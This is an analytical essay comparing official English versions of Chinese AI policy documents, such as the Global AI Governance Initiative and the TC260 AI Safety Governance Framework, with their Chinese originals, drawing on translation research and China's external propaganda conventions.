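# How China's official English versions of AI policy texts differ from the Chinese originals

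## What is an official English version, and which text counts?

Chinese state bodies write their policies on artificial intelligence (AI) in Chinese and also publish some in English. An official English version is one issued by the body that issued the Chinese document, or by another state organ on its behalf. Foreign officials and researchers who do not read Chinese depend on these versions, which do not always match the Chinese.

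The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China issued in October 2023, is a short statement of how countries ought to develop and regulate AI. One clause covers providing AI products and services to other countries. In the Chinese text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, the provider should respect the other country's sovereignty, strictly obey its laws (严格遵守他国法律) and accept its legal jurisdiction (接受他国法律管辖). The English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative*, includes respect for sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws", but leaves out the part about accepting legal jurisdiction. Obeying a country's laws is not quite the same as answering to its courts and regulators, so the English text has one duty fewer. The same ministry published both texts, so the omission is in an official version rather than an outsider's translation.

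### The issuing bodies

The State Council is China's cabinet, headed by the premier. It oversees the ministries and issues administrative regulations (行政法规), which are binding rules that rank just below the laws the national legislature passes. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs is one of those ministries, and the Initiative is part of its diplomacy.

The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and cybersecurity, and it issues much of China's AI regulation. In October 2025, for instance, it and the state planning agency issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which cover the use of AI models in government offices.

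TC260, a more obscure body, is the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards and works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Its full English name is "National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of SAC", where SAC stands for the Standardization Administration of China. In September 2024 it released the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which catalogues AI risks with countermeasures for each and provides guidelines for developers, service providers and users. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 followed in 2025 and 2026. The opening paragraph of version 1.0 lists implementing the Initiative as one of the framework's purposes, which links the technical document to the diplomatic statement.

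The Law Library of Congress' *Translation of National Legislation into English* (2012) lists the website of Xinhua, the state news agency, alongside the government gazettes as a place where significant Chinese legislation, policies and treaties appear.

### Four forms of English text

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs hosts the Initiative as separate Chinese and English documents. Each has three opening paragraphs followed by eleven proposals in the same order, so anyone who reads both languages can line them up quickly. The English file has no translator's name, notes or link to the Chinese, and someone reading only the English gets no hint that a phrase is missing.

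TC260 publishes the Framework as a bilingual booklet. The English of version 1.0 has its own contents page and numbering down to lettered items, which makes it easier to check than a diplomatic statement in plain paragraphs. A web address doesn't reliably show who produced the English, because other sites repost official versions. A European project that posts a standards expert in China reposted the English of version 1.0 with a disclaimer that TC260 had supplied the text and that the project took no responsibility for errors in it. That copy is still an official English version. A commission of the US Congress likewise hosts an official English text of the *Regulation Regarding Procedures for the Formulation of Administrative Ordinances* (2001), issued by China's State Council, which it took from the Chinese government's website in 2013.

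Sometimes the state provides only a news-agency summary in English. In May 2026 Premier Li Qiang signed a decree revising the procedure for making administrative regulations, and the State Council's English website carried Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026). The report gives the revision's effective date and main themes, such as quicker drafting of urgently needed rules. The English contents page of the *State Council Gazette Issue No.15 Serial No.1914* (2026) lists the decree by title. The previous text of these rules had forty articles. A summary omits nearly everything by design, so a missing clause is very weak evidence that anyone wanted to keep it from foreigners. A report like this is not an official English version, though a complete English text that Xinhua released on behalf of the issuing body would be.

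A third-party translation comes from outside the Chinese state. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, translated the Cyberspace Administration's guidelines into English in July 2026, more than nine months after the Chinese text appeared. Unlike the Initiative's English file, CSET's translation names the translator and editor, links to the Chinese source and an archived copy, gives Chinese terms in brackets where the English is awkward, and includes notes on other possible renderings. One note lists "cyber superpower" and "network superpower" as alternatives to "cyber powerhouse", the term used in the main text.

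Even a title can vary by translator. The rules that Li revised have one Chinese title but at least three English ones. The title is "Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Administrative Regulations" in the government's English, ends in "Administrative Ordinances" in the congressional commission's heading, and is "Regulations on the Procedure for Formulating Administrative Regulations" in a bilingual copy of an article from the party newspaper *People's Daily*, Zhang (2026). The decree number (No. 321 for the original, No. 838 for the latest revision) identifies the rules more reliably than any of the English titles.

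### Which version has authority

For Chinese legislation, it is fairly clear that the Chinese text prevails over the English where the two conflict. The Law Library of Congress reported this in a 2012 survey, citing a 2003 notice from the State Council's General Office. The notice gave the State Council's own legal office the final say over English translations of administrative regulations, to keep their quality and wording consistent. At the time of the survey, two offices organised most official English translations of national legislation, one under the legislature and one under the State Council. The survey also mentions a Ministry of Commerce website for foreign investors whose translations were for reference only.

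The State Council's rules on how to make regulations, China's State Council's *行政法规制定程序条例* (2001), point the same way. Under Article 28 of the 2017 text, the version of a regulation in the State Council Gazette is the standard text (标准文本). Under Article 39, the State Council's legal office finalises the official foreign-language translations (外文正式译本). So a translation can be official in the full legal sense and still not be the text that counts. Neither article has a rule for conflicts between languages, which is why the 2003 notice matters. (The latest revision took effect on 1 July 2026, and the article numbers here are those of the version before it.)

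"Official translation" in that legal sense is much narrower than "official English version". The legal office's sign-off applies to administrative regulations, and much of the English that Chinese ministries publish never needed it. The State Council's own English version of these rules departs slightly from the Chinese. It renders "standard text" as "authentic texts" and omits "foreign-language" from "official foreign-language translations". Both differences matter little to a reader, though "authentic" has a technical meaning in treaty law.

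Other rules specify who translates but not which version prevails. In March 2015 the State Council's General Office told all ministries to start compiling English versions of their trade-related rules, according to *China to translate trade-related rules into English* (State Council, 2015). When several departments issue a rule jointly, the one mainly responsible for writing it must also translate it.

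National standards have their own translation rules, which are more relevant to AI because TC260 is a standards committee. Under Article 8 of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *国家标准管理办法* (2022), the measures that govern national standards, technical committees organise and review the translation of standards into foreign languages. Article 7 encourages them to produce the Chinese and foreign versions at the same time. The measures contain no rule on which version prevails. In April 2026 the regulator put 2,613 translated standards online for free, in English, Russian, French and other languages (Xinhua, *China offers 2,613 national standards in foreign languages for free online*, 2026).

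The Initiative falls outside these rules because it is not a law, an administrative regulation or a national standard. Neither the ministry's Chinese file nor its English one has a clause on which language prevails. The Framework is a less clear case because it comes from a standards committee. But it has a version number instead of the code beginning with "GB" that a national standard would have, so the measures on translating standards do not strictly apply to it. They do suggest that publishing an English version is ordinary work for a committee like TC260.

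No published rule gives the Chinese text of either document priority over the English, as the 2003 notice does for regulations. The priority of the Chinese is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one. Officials inside China work from the Chinese text, and it would be strange if the state ranked its English below the Chinese for binding regulations but equal to it for a statement of policy.

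### How treaties differ

Treaties do have language versions of equal authority. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make and interpret treaties, sets the general rules. Under Article 33, when the parties have authenticated a treaty in two or more languages, each text has equal authority unless the treaty provides, or the parties agree, that a particular text prevails if they diverge. The Law Council of Australia's *Navigating the complexities of language and cultural interpretation in international law* explains that an interpreter presumes a term means the same in every authentic text and, if the meanings turn out to differ, reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's object and purpose. A translation into another language does not have equal authority unless the parties grant it.

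In treaties, Chinese and English texts often have equal rank. The UN Watercourses Convention, which covers rivers and lakes that cross borders, is equally authentic in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. According to a commentary on the convention's *Article 37*, courts and tribunals are supposed to compare all the versions and find a common meaning, but in practice they often favour the clearest text or the one in the language they know best.

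If the Initiative were a treaty with equally authentic Chinese and English texts, the missing jurisdiction phrase would be a legal problem that somebody had to solve. A court would start by presuming that the two clauses mean the same thing. Seeing that they differ on their face, it would look for a reading that fits the purpose of the whole treaty. It might decide, for example, that obeying a country's laws includes accepting its jurisdiction. Nobody has to reconcile the two texts of the actual Initiative, because China wrote it alone, no other state has signed either version, and its proposals are only suggestions (the English introduces them with "we would like to suggest the following").

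That means the gap causes no legal problems, but it also goes uncorrected. A foreign official who wants to know the Chinese government's position should read the Chinese text. An official who quotes the English version to Beijing is still quoting words the ministry chose to publish, whatever their legal status.

### Anquan

The Chinese word anquan (安全) complicates every comparison of these documents because it covers both safety, meaning protection from accidental harm, and security, meaning protection from deliberate harm. The CSET translator defines it this way in a note to the Cyberspace Administration's guidelines. The translator then uses "safety", "security" or "safety and security", depending on what the passage seems to require, a choice the Chinese author did not have to make.

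Chinese state bodies have made that choice differently. The word occurs six times in the Chinese text of the Initiative, and the English version uses "security" or "secure" each time. One of the six is "social security" for 社会安全, which here means the security of society, not pensions. TC260 put "Safety" in the English title of the Framework, but the "inherent safety risks" in version 1.0 include stolen model parameters and cut-off chip supplies, which most English speakers would call security problems.

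"Safety" in one English document and "security" in another may well translate the same Chinese word, and neither translation is a mistake. But an English reader who takes "AI safety" to mean only accidents and runaway systems will misunderstand what the Framework covers.

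## How often do China's official translations differ from the originals, and how are differences found?

The omission of the jurisdiction phrase from the English Initiative could be a rare slip or normal practice, depending on how often official translations differ from the Chinese. The main count comes from Sabine Mokry, a political scientist who compared 91 Chinese foreign policy speeches and documents from 2013 to 2019 with their official English versions and found differences in more than half. The study appeared in *Foreign Policy Analysis* in 2022, and Mokry's *What's Lost in Translation?* summarises it for readers outside the field.

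### How Mokry compared the texts

No dataset of Chinese foreign policy statements existed, so Mokry assembled one. *The construction of China's national interest* (Mokry, 2023), a doctoral dissertation that uses much the same collection, describes the process. Mokry searched the foreign ministry's website and a party database of Xi Jinping's speeches, and checked the results against a separate database of senior officials' public appearances.

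The dissertation lists 97 statements, six more than the translation study. Mokry notes that the government publishes official English versions of most of these documents, which may explain the difference. Xi's speeches to international audiences make up 46 of the 97, and other leaders' international speeches another 12. The rest are 14 policy papers, eight domestic speeches by Xi, seven by the foreign minister, seven annual government work reports, two reports to the Communist Party's five-yearly congress and one five-year plan. Any overall percentage therefore mainly reflects Chinese leaders' speeches to international audiences.

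Many of these documents are only partly about foreign policy, and Mokry compared only passages that describe the state of the world, China's goals in it, or general proposals for dealing with other countries. Mokry left out domestic affairs, such as the economy, and policy towards particular countries or regions. That selection suited a dissertation about China's national interest in general.

Mokry then sorted the differences into three types. A minor difference changes the wording but not the meaning. A difference in degree conveys essentially the same meaning more strongly or more weakly. A substantive difference changes the meaning, often because one version leaves something out. Mokry's summary has one example of each:

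| Type | Chinese | Mokry's translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 国际形势 | international situation | world |
| Degree | 推动构建 | push forward the establishment of | build |
| Substantive | 当代全球治理体系 | the current global governance system | the global governance system |

The example of a difference in degree comes from Xi's 2017 report to the 19th Party Congress, where both versions refer to building a "community with a shared future for mankind". The example of a substantive difference comes from a 2019 policy paper, in a sentence that puts the United Nations at the core of the system. Only one version includes the word "current", which leaves room for a different system later. Without it, the UN's central place sounds more permanent.

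These are judgement calls. Another coder might well count the missing "current" as a difference in degree, and it's arguable whether "build" is stronger or weaker than "push forward the establishment of". The jurisdiction phrase in the Initiative is easier to classify. The difference is substantive because the Chinese includes a duty that the English omits.

Mokry also judged whether the differences in degree and substance changed the intentions that China signals, which takes more interpretation than spotting a missing word.

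### What Mokry found

Almost half of the statements contained at least one difference in degree or one substantive difference. "More than half" contained a difference of any kind, so probably few statements had only minor differences.

By Mokry's count, 91% of the substantive differences and 68% of the differences in degree changed the intention that the text signalled. In 70% of the substantive differences, the Chinese version showed more ambition that conflicted with existing international norms and rules than the English did. In the Chinese report to the 19th Party Congress, for example, the government intends to accelerate the transformation of the global governance system, while in the official English it has encouraged the system's evolution.

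Some of the omissions are long. The official English version of Xi's 2016 speech to the G20 summit omits a detailed account of problems in the international environment. The English version of a 2015 speech at a summit with Latin American countries omits a long description of how developing countries had gained strength and shifted the international distribution of power.

Where the versions differed in degree, the Chinese version tended to use stronger verbs for China's own initiatives and to put more weight on China's part in solving global problems, especially conflicts. Where they differed in substance, the Chinese text was usually more detailed, with more about threats and Chinese proposals, and named areas and organisations for cooperation. Some differences in substance were slighter. For example, a 2014 statement at the UN General Assembly called on others to follow the "spirit of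 the UN Charter" in Chinese, but mentioned only the Charter in English.

Ordinary shortening could also explain the extra detail. A translator who shortens a long speech will cut description first, and the description in these speeches is about threats and shifting power. The 70% figure shows the direction most of the differences take, but it doesn't establish that anyone made the cuts to remove that content, and the motive is disputed.

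#### By type of document

Both party congress reports contained differences, mostly in degree, and averaged three differences in degree each. These reports are the most authoritative documents in the Chinese system, and they differed most consistently, though two reports is a tiny sample. Xi's domestic speeches contained no differences in degree, and the remaining types of document averaged about one for every two documents. Most of the domestic speeches by Xi and the foreign ministers, and most of the policy papers, contained no differences of any kind.

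Mokry also separated strategic documents, which are the congress reports and Xi's speeches, from more focused policy-planning documents, such as work reports and policy papers. Substantive differences were far more prominent in the strategic documents, and minor ones in the policy-planning documents. But Mokry also writes that both kinds of difference were spread equally across document types, which is hard to reconcile with that finding.

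#### Over time

Minor differences fell from about two per document in 2013 to almost none by 2019. Substantive differences rose until 2014, fell until 2017 and then increased sharply in 2019. A difference found in a 2019 document was therefore more likely to be substantive than one found in a 2013 document.

The trend in differences of degree is less trustworthy. Mokry describes a sharp drop from 2012 to 2013, then a low level until a spike around 2017, but the sample is supposed to start in 2013. One of the two congress reports probably dates from November 2012. If so, the 2012 average may come from that report alone. The spike around 2017 coincides with the next congress. Because congress reports contain the most differences of degree, the pattern may partly reflect when congresses were held rather than a change in how officials translate.

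### How far the numbers apply to AI texts

Mokry compared selected passages, so a document without differences in those passages may still have some elsewhere. "More than half" is therefore a minimum for the share of documents that differ, at least by Mokry's definitions.

Mokry's overall rate can't be applied to AI policy texts. The sample ends in 2019, four years before the Initiative and five before the first version of the Framework. It contains no technical standards or regulations, so nothing in it resembles the Framework's catalogue of risks and countermeasures. The Initiative is closer to the sample, since it is a diplomatic statement with a world view, goals and proposals. Its form is more like a policy paper than a speech, and most of Mokry's policy papers had no differences, which suggests that the Initiative probably has fewer than the overall rate implies. But this is weak evidence,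 because it comes from only 14 papers, on other subjects and from another office.

Nobody seems to have replicated the study. Mokry put the selected statements and an overview of the differences online as *Replication Data for: What is lost in translation?*, so other researchers could recode the material. *Publications by Dr Sabine Mokry*, a list from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, includes no second study of translations.

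Other studies search large collections of text, called corpora, for patterns. Pan, Kim and Li (2020), in *Institutional versus individual translations of Chinese political texts*, compared translations by a Chinese government-affiliated publisher with those by an individual translator in the UK. The publisher's translations regularly changed how the text addressed its readers, presented actions and identified the people involved. The individual translator is a useful control because some changes occur whenever anyone translates Chinese political prose into English. Yang (2023), in *A Corpus-based CDA Study of Ideological Mediation through Translation Shifts*, applied a similar approach to the official English version of *The Governance of China*, Xi's collected speeches and writings. Mengjie Zhang (2026), in *Transformation and permanence*, traced political concepts through the Spanish versions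 of the 2012, 2017 and 2022 congress reports.

The corpus study *Hedges in Bidirectional Translations of Publicity-Oriented Documents* (2023) found that hedges, words such as "may" or "to some extent" that soften a claim, tend to be more frequent in English political texts than in Chinese ones, whether the English is translated or original. A translator who wants the text to read like normal English may therefore soften a sentence without any policy motive, so habit is always a possible reason that an official English version is milder than the Chinese. Bell (2022), in *Translators and traitors*, likewise advises discretion in deciding which differences in the foreign ministry's translations are worth noting.

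*The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)* covers 335 Chinese texts and their third-party English translations from *Interpret: China*, an online archive at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. The archive's picture of China comes more from which texts it includes and how it presents them than from systematic departures from the Chinese. This is mildly reassuring for anyone using a third-party translation to check an official one.

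None of this work is specifically about AI policy, so the comparisons of the Initiative and the Framework have to start from the texts. They use Mokry's categories, but there is no known rate at which official translations of AI policy texts differ from the originals.

### Finding differences by machine

Someone who reads both languages can find differences by comparing the two versions directly. For people who don't read Chinese, Mokry also tried running the Chinese through two machine translation services, Google Translate and DeepL, and comparing the results with the official English.

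Every difference in degree that Mokry had found by hand was visible in the machine translations, as were 94.7% of the substantive differences with Google Translate and 97.4% with DeepL. Those percentages would fit 36 and 37 out of 38 differences, or 72 and 74 out of 76, so each service missed only a few. Only one difference was missed by both. The English version of a 2019 policy paper called China "a country" that had suffered abuse and humiliation, where the Chinese had 大国, a great power.

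Mokry already knew where the differences were, though, so the test showed only that a known difference is usually visible in a machine translation. Finding unknown differences is harder, because a machine translation differs from the official English in almost every sentence, usually in ways that don't matter. The percentages don't measure how many harmless variations there are for each real difference.

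Translation tools have also changed since 2022. Many people would now use a large language model, a general-purpose system that can translate a text and answer questions about it. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a collection of AI governance documents for testing models, gives some idea of how common this has become. Of its 71 documents in languages other than English, 57 were translated by a language model and only three come with an English version from the issuing body. Of the 23 in Chinese, 11 have a machine translation and 12 have no English version.

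To look for differences with a language model, a user can either have it translate the Chinese and then compare the result with the official English, as Mokry did, or give it both versions and ask what differs.

#### When the translation hides the difference

*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) compared these two approaches on operator manuals for farm machinery, in 24 languages besides English. As with diplomatic texts, the reader knows English and needs to find out whether a text in another language matches. Each test passage contained one planted error, which was a wrong number or unit, a word replaced by its opposite, a "must" weakened to "should" or "may", a missing "not", or a missing condition.

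Oksanen first trained a small language model on other manuals from the same manufacturer and had it translate the altered passages back into English. Many of the errors were missing from the translations, most often the weakened obligations, even though the usual scores for translation quality rose. The model had learned to reproduce the manufacturer's English, so it tended to write what the manual ought to contain instead of translating the altered text accurately.

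This is a real concern for Chinese policy texts. Changing "must" to "should" is a typical difference in degree. Chinese official phrases have standard English equivalents, and large language models were very likely trained on many official translations, including those of the best-known documents. A model translating the Chinese Initiative could reproduce the published English and also omit the jurisdiction phrase. The reader would then see two matching English texts and conclude that nothing was missing.

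It is only a worry so far. Oksanen's model was small and trained on one company's manuals, which is an extreme case of familiarity. In an earlier study that Oksanen reviews, English speakers who knew no Spanish had to decide whether English-to-Spanish translations were fit to share. A back-translation from a general system improved their decisions more than any other kind of help. Mokry also got good results with Google Translate and DeepL, although the official English of Xi's speeches had been public for years.

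#### Asking for the differences directly

The direct approach, which trains a model to read both versions and report differences, did better on Oksanen's planted errors. It caught most of them but did poorly on errors in units. On real Finnish translations, however, most of its alerts were false because it flagged ordinary features of Finnish wording. A reader who doesn't know Finnish could not tell the false alerts from the real ones.

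Real government texts are hard for larger models as well. *SwissGov-RSD* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) collected 224 pages from Swiss government websites in English, German, French and Italian, and paid students to mark every word whose meaning differed between the English and another version. Language models given the same task scored much lower than on artificial test texts, by up to 78 points on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the human ranking. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, are far behind current ones, so the size of the gap is out of date.

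The results from the human markers are less outdated. When two students marked the same pages, their scores agreed only moderately, between 44 and 65 points on that scale. They often disagreed about where a difference began and ended, and sometimes about how serious it was. Mokry's three categories are simpler than the students' five levels of difference, but the same kind of disagreement is likely.

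The Swiss pages also suggest that such differences are common and need not be deliberate. The students marked roughly 10% to 17% of the words as different in meaning, and one English page lacks a paragraph on emergency calls that appears in the German version. Wastl and colleagues attribute such gaps to translation errors and to updates made in one language but not another.

Neither project tested Chinese, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect. It probably makes sense to have a language model compare the two versions directly and list possible differences, then have someone who reads Chinese check each one. A third-party translation helps with the checking if its translator worked from the Chinese rather than the official English. The list can still be incomplete, so an empty list doesn't prove that the versions match.

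### A worked example: the first sentence of the Action Plan

China released the Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. The Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf published the official English version as *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). It opens by calling AI a new frontier in human development, a key driving force of technological and industrial change, and "an international public good that benefits humanity", without qualifying any of these descriptions with "can" or "may".

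The newsletter Sinocism (2025) published a third-party translation with the Chinese under each paragraph. In it, AI "can also serve as" an international public good. The Chinese passage makes three claims about AI. The first two, that AI is a new field and that it is an important driving force, use the plain verb 是 ("is"), but the third uses 也可以是 ("can also be"). The official translator therefore dropped a qualification that Sinocism kept.

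The Chinese means that AI can be a public good, which leaves open whether it already is one. "Can *become*" isn't quite accurate, because the text doesn't use 成为, the usual word for "become".

The first step in classifying the difference is to check whether both versions make the point. They do, since both connect AI with an international public good that benefits humanity. The second step is to check whether the change affects the meaning. It does, because "can be" and "is" mean different things, so the difference is more than minor.

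Mokry's dissertation offers a way to separate differences of degree from differences of substance. To track how Chinese policy changed over time, Mokry split statements into parts, including the verb and the object. A new verb with the same object counts as a change in degree, and a new object counts as a change of issue. Mokry designed this method to compare documents from different years, but it also fits the examples from the translation study. "Push forward the establishment of" and "build" are different verbs with the same object, while "the current global governance system" and "the global governance system" are different objects. In the Action Plan, the verb changes from "can be" to "is" but the object stays the same, so the difference is one of degree.

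Mokry's test is whether the versions convey essentially the same meaning to a different extent, and here they do, because the English expresses the same idea with more certainty. The difference could still be called substantive. Economists use "public good" for something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use doesn't use up, like the light from a lighthouse. Much of today's AI is a paid service, so a reader could accept that AI *can* be a public good and deny that it *is* one.

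The difference is probably not minor. The phrase 也可以是 could be stylistic variety at the end of a list, but the drafters had just used 是 twice and could have used it a third time. They chose a weaker phrase for the most contestable of the three claims.

The official English is stronger than the Chinese here because it drops the hedge. This is unusual, since the Chinese tended to have the stronger verbs in Mokry's sample, and English political texts tend to contain more hedges. The change may also slightly affect the intention the text signals, because Mokry's dissertation includes offering global public goods among the six components of China's national interest, alongside aims such as leading global governance. Mokry groups aid, infrastructure and the Belt and Road under global public goods. The official English puts AI in this category, while the Chinese only allows that it could belong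 there.

The rest of the opening paragraph has several minor differences that a machine comparison might flag. For example, the Chinese has 同球共济, a play on the idiom for people pulling together in the same boat, with "globe" in place of "boat". The official English, "global solidarity", and Sinocism's "global cooperation" both keep the meaning but lose the pun.

The paragraph ends with a list of qualities for the digital future, the last two of which are 安全 (anquan) and 可靠. The official English translates them as "safe, and secure", using the UN's wording. The sentence refers to the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement whose English text also describes the intended future as "safe and secure". Without that context, "secure" looks like a mistranslation, because 可靠 normally means "reliable", and Sinocism translates it as "trustworthy".

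## What conventions govern official translation for foreign readers?

China's party-state treats communication with foreigners as a separate line of work, with its own doctrine and translators. Under this doctrine, officials are supposed to adapt what they say to foreign audiences, but the translators' professional rule is to be faithful to the Chinese. Both principles shape the official English of political documents, so some differences between versions are routine whatever the subject.

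### External propaganda

The Chinese name for this work is 外宣 (waixuan), or external propaganda. In a study of Mao's wartime external propaganda, Chen Jiyin and Liu Jiaxuan (2025) distinguish it from internal propaganda by its aim. External propaganda passes information to a target country to change how people there see the sender, while internal propaganda builds agreement within the organisation.

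By 1938 the Communist Party had a committee for translating its leaders' writings and placing articles abroad, according to Lyhne-Gold's *External Propaganda*, an entry in a dictionary of party language. After the People's Republic was founded in 1949, the party worked on the principle of 内外有别 (neiwai you bie), "inside and outside are different". Under this principle, foreign audiences are considered fundamentally unlike Chinese ones, so material for them has to suit their cultures, habits and languages. Keeping the two audiences separate was easy when domestic broadcasts stayed in China and foreign-language magazines went abroad, but now anyone can open both versions of a document side by side. Lyhne-Gold cites a *People's Daily* commentary whose writer admitted that the internet had challenged the principle but expected it to go on guiding foreign communication.

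*Black and White and Red All Over* (Bachman, 2020) describes how domestic propaganda offices and foreign affairs departments long shared the work of external propaganda, which had no apparatus of its own. In 2004 the party set up a central group to oversee it, and after a run of bad publicity before the 2008 Olympics the party set aside $6 billion for six major media outlets. Bachman's survey of external propaganda organisations includes the Cyberspace Administration, which guides TC260, the committee that issued the Framework. The committee is therefore close to the external propaganda system, though that doesn't make the Framework propaganda.

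Xi Jinping has made the work more urgent. According to China Media Project (2026), Xi presents a stronger international voice as necessary for the party's survival. In his account, Mao ended foreign aggression and Deng Xiaoping ended hunger and poverty, leaving Western criticism as the third national affliction to overcome.

The best-known advice for translators is the "three closenesses" (三贴近) of Huang Youyi, a former deputy head and editor-in-chief of the state's foreign-languages publishing group. Huang advises that translations for foreigners stay close to the reality of China's development, to foreign readers' need for information about China, and to their habits of thought. Translation scholars have since applied the advice to much narrower subjects, such as the local culture of Fuzhou in *三贴近视角下闽都文化外宣英译研究*. Huang told Diplomacy Talk (2023) that the most important thing was to understand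 how foreign countries tell their own stories and why their journalists ask the questions they do.

The advice is about presentation, and having to stay close to Chinese reality limits how far a translator can adapt the content. But "what foreign readers need" is loose enough that an editor could use it to justify cutting almost anything foreigners might find dull or off-putting.

### The 2021 Politburo session

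On 31 May 2021 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on international communication. Xi called for "precise" communication tailored to different regions, countries and groups, which takes the inside/outside principle a step further by dividing the outsiders too. The Chinese readout appears in a collection of study materials from Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2021). The official English is Xi (2023), in *Present an Accurate, Multidimensional and Panoramic Image of China*, from the fourth volume of *The Governance of China*. The Chinese text of the book may differ a little from the readout, but the English has clearly been through some adaptation of its own:

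| Chinese readout | Close translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 作出积极贡献 | make an active contribution | "contribute" |
| 必须加强顶层设计 | must strengthen top-level design | "should strengthen top-level design" |
| 大外宣格局 | a broad external propaganda set-up | "framework for international communication" |
| 意识形态工作责任制 | responsibility system for ideological work | "key responsibilities" |
| 讲究舆论斗争的策略和艺术 | pay attention to the strategy and art of public opinion struggle | "adopt the appropriate tactics and techniques" |

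The omission of "active" is trivial. The change from "must" to "should" looks more serious, but a single modal verb is poor evidence, because elsewhere in the same speech 要, a looser word that can mean "should" or "will", is translated as "must".

By contrast, the English has no equivalent for "public opinion struggle" (舆论斗争), which Xi uses twice in the Chinese. By Mokry's categories this is a substantive difference, because it removes the idea that China is in a fight over public opinion. The omission can't have hidden much, though, because the Chinese readout was public and foreign journalists quoted the phrase in English that June, for instance in *Xi wants a 'lovable' country*, a press report reposted by Ohio State University.

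That headline comes from another phrase in the speech, Xi's call for an image of China that is 可信、可爱、可敬. The state's own translators differed on the middle word, ke'ai. Xinhua's *Xi stresses improving China's international communication capacity* (2021) has "reliable, admirable and respectable". The next day, Xu's (2021) report for the state newspaper *China Daily*, *Improve international communication, Xi says*, had "trustworthy, lovable and respectable". The book has "worthy of friendship, trust and respect". In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Lost in Translation*, the linguist Zhengdao Ye blames the BBC for misrepresenting Xi with "loveable", because ke'ai in formal Chinese often goes with words like "motherland" and doesn't suggest cuddliness. Ye is probably right about the Chinese, but the criticism of the BBC seems harsh, since *China Daily* chose the same word.

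### Who produces the English?

Civil servants in the foreign ministry's Department of Translation and Interpretation translate China's foreign policy statements. Mokry describes them as graduates of top universities who have passed a strict selection process and usually belong to the party. This department presumably translated the Initiative.

Bell notes that the ministry's translations often rest on edited paraphrases of what a leader or spokesperson said, which can create differences before translation begins. This is less likely with a written statement such as the Initiative than with a speech or press conference.

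The party's own bodies handle its most important texts. Its Institute of Party History and Literature absorbed the old Central Compilation and Translation Bureau in 2018. According to the foreign-languages publishing group (中国外文局, now called China International Communications Group in English) in a 2020 announcement, it jointly edited the third volume of *The Governance of China* with the institute and the Central Propaganda Department. The group's press published the volume in Chinese and English.

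The fullest account of how the group works is *《中国关键词》英译实践探微* (2018), which describes *China Keywords*, the group's multilingual guide to Chinese political terms. The account is by an insider who helped run the project and edit its English entries. A translator drafts the entry, a foreign expert revises the English, an editor checks the revision, and a senior reviewer approves the final text. Specialists from China and abroad also met to discuss the English entries.

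Similar meetings produce approved glossaries. In May 2019 more than 40 translation experts from ministries, state media and universities discussed difficult terms, and the China Academy of Translation (2019) published the 27 renderings they agreed on, explicitly for other external propaganda units to consult. Bilingual extracts from the main report of the October 2022 party congress were circulating within four days of its opening. Local governments pass the terms on. Beijing's foreign affairs office (2021) reprinted the publishing group's list, and Yunnan's foreign affairs office (2024) compiled one for the province and invited corrections.

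These lists don't always set a single translation. The 2019 list gives four different English versions of one remark by Xi about serving the people. It has nothing on AI and no rule for anquan, though it translates 平安中国, literally "peaceful China", as "a safe and secure China". Translators of AI texts could look up the slogans but had to choose much of the technical vocabulary themselves. There is no published account of who translated the Framework, and the publishing group's four steps may not have applied to it.

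Outsiders' translations increasingly compete with the official versions. In 2025 a WeChat channel written mainly by a translator at the publishing group warned that the official versions were no longer the absolute authority on translating Chinese material. Orange Wang reported this in *‘Hawkish’ interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation*, published in Pearls and Irritations.

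### What the translators say about their work

Wang Naosheng, a foreign ministry translator whom Mokry cites from the *Chinese Translators Journal*, calls fidelity the basic requirement and says that translators weigh every word repeatedly. A ministry translator has every reason to say this in a professional journal, but translators elsewhere in the system told an outside researcher much the same thing.

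Hu (2020), in *The Reception of Translated Foreign-Affairs Discourse*, interviewed 14 translators at Chinese institutions. Hu gave them four official texts, each in three English versions that ranged from nearly word-for-word to a free rewriting, and asked them to rank the versions. They liked the freest versions least. (So did 22 readers in Australia, who on most of the texts preferred the version in the middle.)

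The translators' reasons had a lot to do with risk. One said that a translator has no right to omit information, and a translation manager called an incomplete version unacceptable however good its English. Anyone in the office can compare the two texts and spot an omission, whereas foreign readers rarely complain. Several interviewees doubted that there were any foreign readers, and for one, the reader who mattered was the boss. Another described an interpreter who gave the gist of a classical saying about mountains and gods. The foreign minister, Qian Qichen, who knew some English, complained that he hadn't heard the words "mountain" and "gods".

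They allowed themselves more freedom with jokes and pleasantries than with politics. One said that a translator has to follow the original as closely as possible on state policy or anything sensitive.

In one exception, a local foreign affairs office told an interpreter on several occasions to introduce a provincial party secretary to foreign investors as the "governor", because it wanted to make the party less prominent in business meetings. Hu points out that this happened in speech, while written translations kept the party terms. This is one interpreter's account, but it fits the other interviews, in which translators avoid changing political content on their own initiative but will change it when a client asks.

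Hu found very little evidence on translators at the national level. The interviews are a guide to professional habits across the system, but they can't show how the ministry translated the Initiative.

### Standard substitutions

The Chinese word 宣传 is neutral and covers advertising a product as well as spreading a party line. "Propaganda" in modern English implies deceit, so official translations avoid it, often using "publicity" instead. The Central Propaganda Department calls itself the "Publicity Department" in English, *China Daily*'s bilingual report on the 2021 session uses "CPC's publicity", and the English abstract of Zhu Yihua's 2019 interview with Huang uses "publicity translation" for waixuan work. "Publicity" is a fairer translation for a tourism campaign than for a department that controls the news. The English version of Xi's 2021 speech uses "international communication" instead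 of either word.

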